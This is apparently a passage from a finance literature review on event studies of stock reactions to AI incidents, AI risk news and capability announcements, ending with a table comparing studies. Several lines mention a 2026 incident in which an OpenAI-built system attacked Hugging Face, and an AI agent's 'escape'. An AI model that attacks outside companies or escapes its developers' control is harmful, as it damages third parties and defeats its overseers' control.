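Data breaches suit event studies unusually well. They are frequent, they hit companies in unrelated industries on unrelated dates, and listed US companies report material breaches on a standard form. A breach at a retailer has little bearing on a chipmaker's share price, so researchers can use companies like the chipmaker to estimate how the retailer's shares would have moved without the breach. AI developers' incidents have none of these advantages, and the developers disclose them in blog posts that follow no standard format.

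If a developer worth $400 billion lost 0.3% to 0.8% of its value, the average loss for breached companies, the incident would cost it $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. With daily noise of 3%, a researcher would need about 110 unrelated incidents to detect even the larger loss reliably.

There is good reason to expect a different loss, though, because the company that discloses a breach is usually its victim. In July 2026 the victim was Hugging Face, and OpenAI had made the system that attacked it. That puts OpenAI closer to a manufacturer with a dangerous product, like Volkswagen or the carmakers that recalled vehicles. Industrial accidents may be a better guide. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali cite a study of 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries between 1990 and 2005, after which the companies' shares fell by an average of 0.76% on the day.

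Investors know roughly what a data breach costs because they have seen hundreds. They have little idea what regulators might do after an AI agent attacks another company, so their reactions could be much larger and vary more than their reactions to breaches. Unlike a breach, an agent's escape also contains some good news about the company's products.

Breach estimates are therefore a reasonable guide to how a developer's share price will react when it loses its customers' data. When an AI agent attacks an outside company, they are a reasonable guide only to the reaction of that company's share price.

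Better reporting would remove one of these differences. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose extending the US disclosure rule for cyber incidents to AI. Companies would have to report events such as systematic model failures, major outages and errors that require them to compensate or assist many customers. Researchers would then have reliable dates and reports in a common format.

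### Risk news and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, treat the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 as news about AI's dangers and test whether investors marked down companies that seemed badly prepared for them. They measure preparation with ESG scores, which rate how a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. They exclude technology firms, so the study covers users of AI rather than its developers.

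Companies in the lowest fifth of scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9% from the day before the release to ten trading days after it, compared with +1.0% for those in the highest fifth. The link between scores and returns was much stronger among companies more exposed to AI and came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. The prices of options that pay out in a crash also rose more for companies with weak scores, while changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between the two groups. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for bearing the risk of an AI disaster.

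The option prices are the best evidence for this, because general news about profits would not obviously affect them in the same way. But much other news came out during the window. The head of the US Federal Reserve hinted at slower interest rate rises on the day of the release, and new inflation figures and a rate increase came on the last two days of the window. Cohn and colleagues' tests on ordinary dates also showed that company characteristics often seemed to explain returns over only five days, compared with twelve in this window.

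The later returns are also too large for a higher required return to explain. Among companies exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought those with low scores and bet against those with high scores gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024, or 24% a year. If a share is worth its yearly payout divided by 5% (the required return minus growth), raising the required return by 0.2 points lowers its price by about 4%, which matches the initial gap. But investors would then expect only 0.2 points of extra return a year, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as unexpectedly good business for the companies with low scores.

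The second test uses the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday, November 17, 2023, about half an hour before the US market closed. Companies with low scores again did worse than companies with high scores, mainly among firms exposed to AI. Ceccarelli and Wang argue that the dismissal raised worries about safety and governance but gave investors no new information about how productive AI was.

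That is doubtful, because companies that relied on OpenAI's models suddenly had reason to fear losing their supplier. Microsoft's shares fell by 1.7% that Friday and rose by 2.1% on Monday, after it announced it would hire Altman. His return to OpenAI within five days offers a way to separate the two explanations, because it should have eased the fear of losing a supplier but might well have left worries about safety unchanged.

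### Do investors charge for AI risk?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, instead examines whether shares that respond to news about AI risk earn higher returns over the years. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk. Shen used a statistical model to sort them into 18 topics, then matched the 14 relevant ones to the seven areas of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Four areas produced a usable daily series: privacy and security, misinformation, misuse, and social and environmental harm.

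The next step was to estimate how strongly each share responded to surprises in each series. Only the response to misinformation was reliably related to returns. The shares that rose most with misinformation surprises earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that rose least, after adjustment for the usual factors. The result held in the years before ChatGPT and in all 30 versions of the main test, though those versions share most of their data.

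The name of the series is misleading because its peaks mostly follow news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act, US executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen suggests that such news makes future rules clearer, and that investors want extra return for holding shares that do badly when the rules are unclear.

The area closest to the 2026 incidents (AI system safety, failures and limitations) did not produce a usable series. This does not mean that safety failures cost shareholders nothing. An investor who owns hundreds of companies can ignore the risk that one of them has an incident, and so demands no extra return for it, but that company's shares can still fall by 10% when the incident happens. A study of long-run returns cannot detect such a loss, and an event study cannot show whether investors demand an extra return for the risk.

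Shen's weak results for privacy and security seem to conflict with Ceccarelli and Wang's, which were strongest in that area, but the two studies measured different things. Shen measured how share prices responded to newspaper coverage over ten years, while Ceccarelli and Wang used a rating of how well a company protects data.

### Capability news

The event study in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* shows how large reactions to capability news can be. It covers 31 firms and three dates in early 2026 on which investors learned more about what Anthropic's agents could do, such as modernising old computer code. Eight companies earn money from maintaining or replacing old systems. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies run such systems, and seven software and infrastructure companies serve as the control group. Average abnormal returns over three days were:

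| Date | Service companies | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| February 24 | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| March 5 | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The model uses the control group's return in place of the market return, so the control group's average abnormal return is zero by construction. But the group includes Microsoft, Amazon, Adobe and Salesforce, whose value also depends on what AI agents can do. If news of better agents lowered the control group by 3%, the service companies would have fallen by about 9% in February, assuming they normally move one for one with the group. Johannesson and colleagues warn about the same problem with industry indexes.

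The February figure's standard error of 1.4 points assumes that the eight companies are independent. If their abnormal returns had a correlation of 0.4, correcting for their shared date would shrink t from −4.6 to about −1.8. The paper calls the exercise exploratory.

Capability news can also raise share prices. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that after DeepSeek released its free model in January 2025, US companies highly exposed to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to less exposed ones. Those short of money gained more, which fits the idea that a free model made AI cheaper to adopt. Pooling these results with those on incidents would average gains from cheaper AI with losses from AI failures.

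### The studies side by side

| Study | Type of news | Treated firms and events | Comparison | Assumptions or alternatives checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durongkadej and colleagues | AI incidents | 5 financial firms | Firms without incidents, for bankruptcy risk and cash flow | Spillover to the industry |
| Song and colleagues | AI incidents | 120 failures at listed firms | Predicted return | Differences by size, year, industry and type |
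| Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali | Cyber-attacks | 776 news items | Three-factor model | A four-factor model; removal of other financial news |
| Maréchal and colleagues | Cyber-attacks | 73 firms, 167 incidents | Three-factor model | Correlation; volatility around incidents; a model without factors |
| Block | Cyber-attacks | 36 firms, 54 filings | None | None |
| Ceccarelli and Wang | AI risk | Listed US firms outside technology, 2 dates | Firms with higher ESG scores | AI exposure; other ratings; a second date |
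| Shen | AI risk | Listed US firms, 7,787 articles | Shares less sensitive to the news | Other factor models and periods |
| *AI Agents in Financial Markets* | AI capability | 24 firms, 3 dates | 7 software and infrastructure firms | Trading volume |
| Zhao | AI capability | Listed US firms, 1 release | Firms less exposed to generative AI | Differences by financial constraints and need for secrecy |
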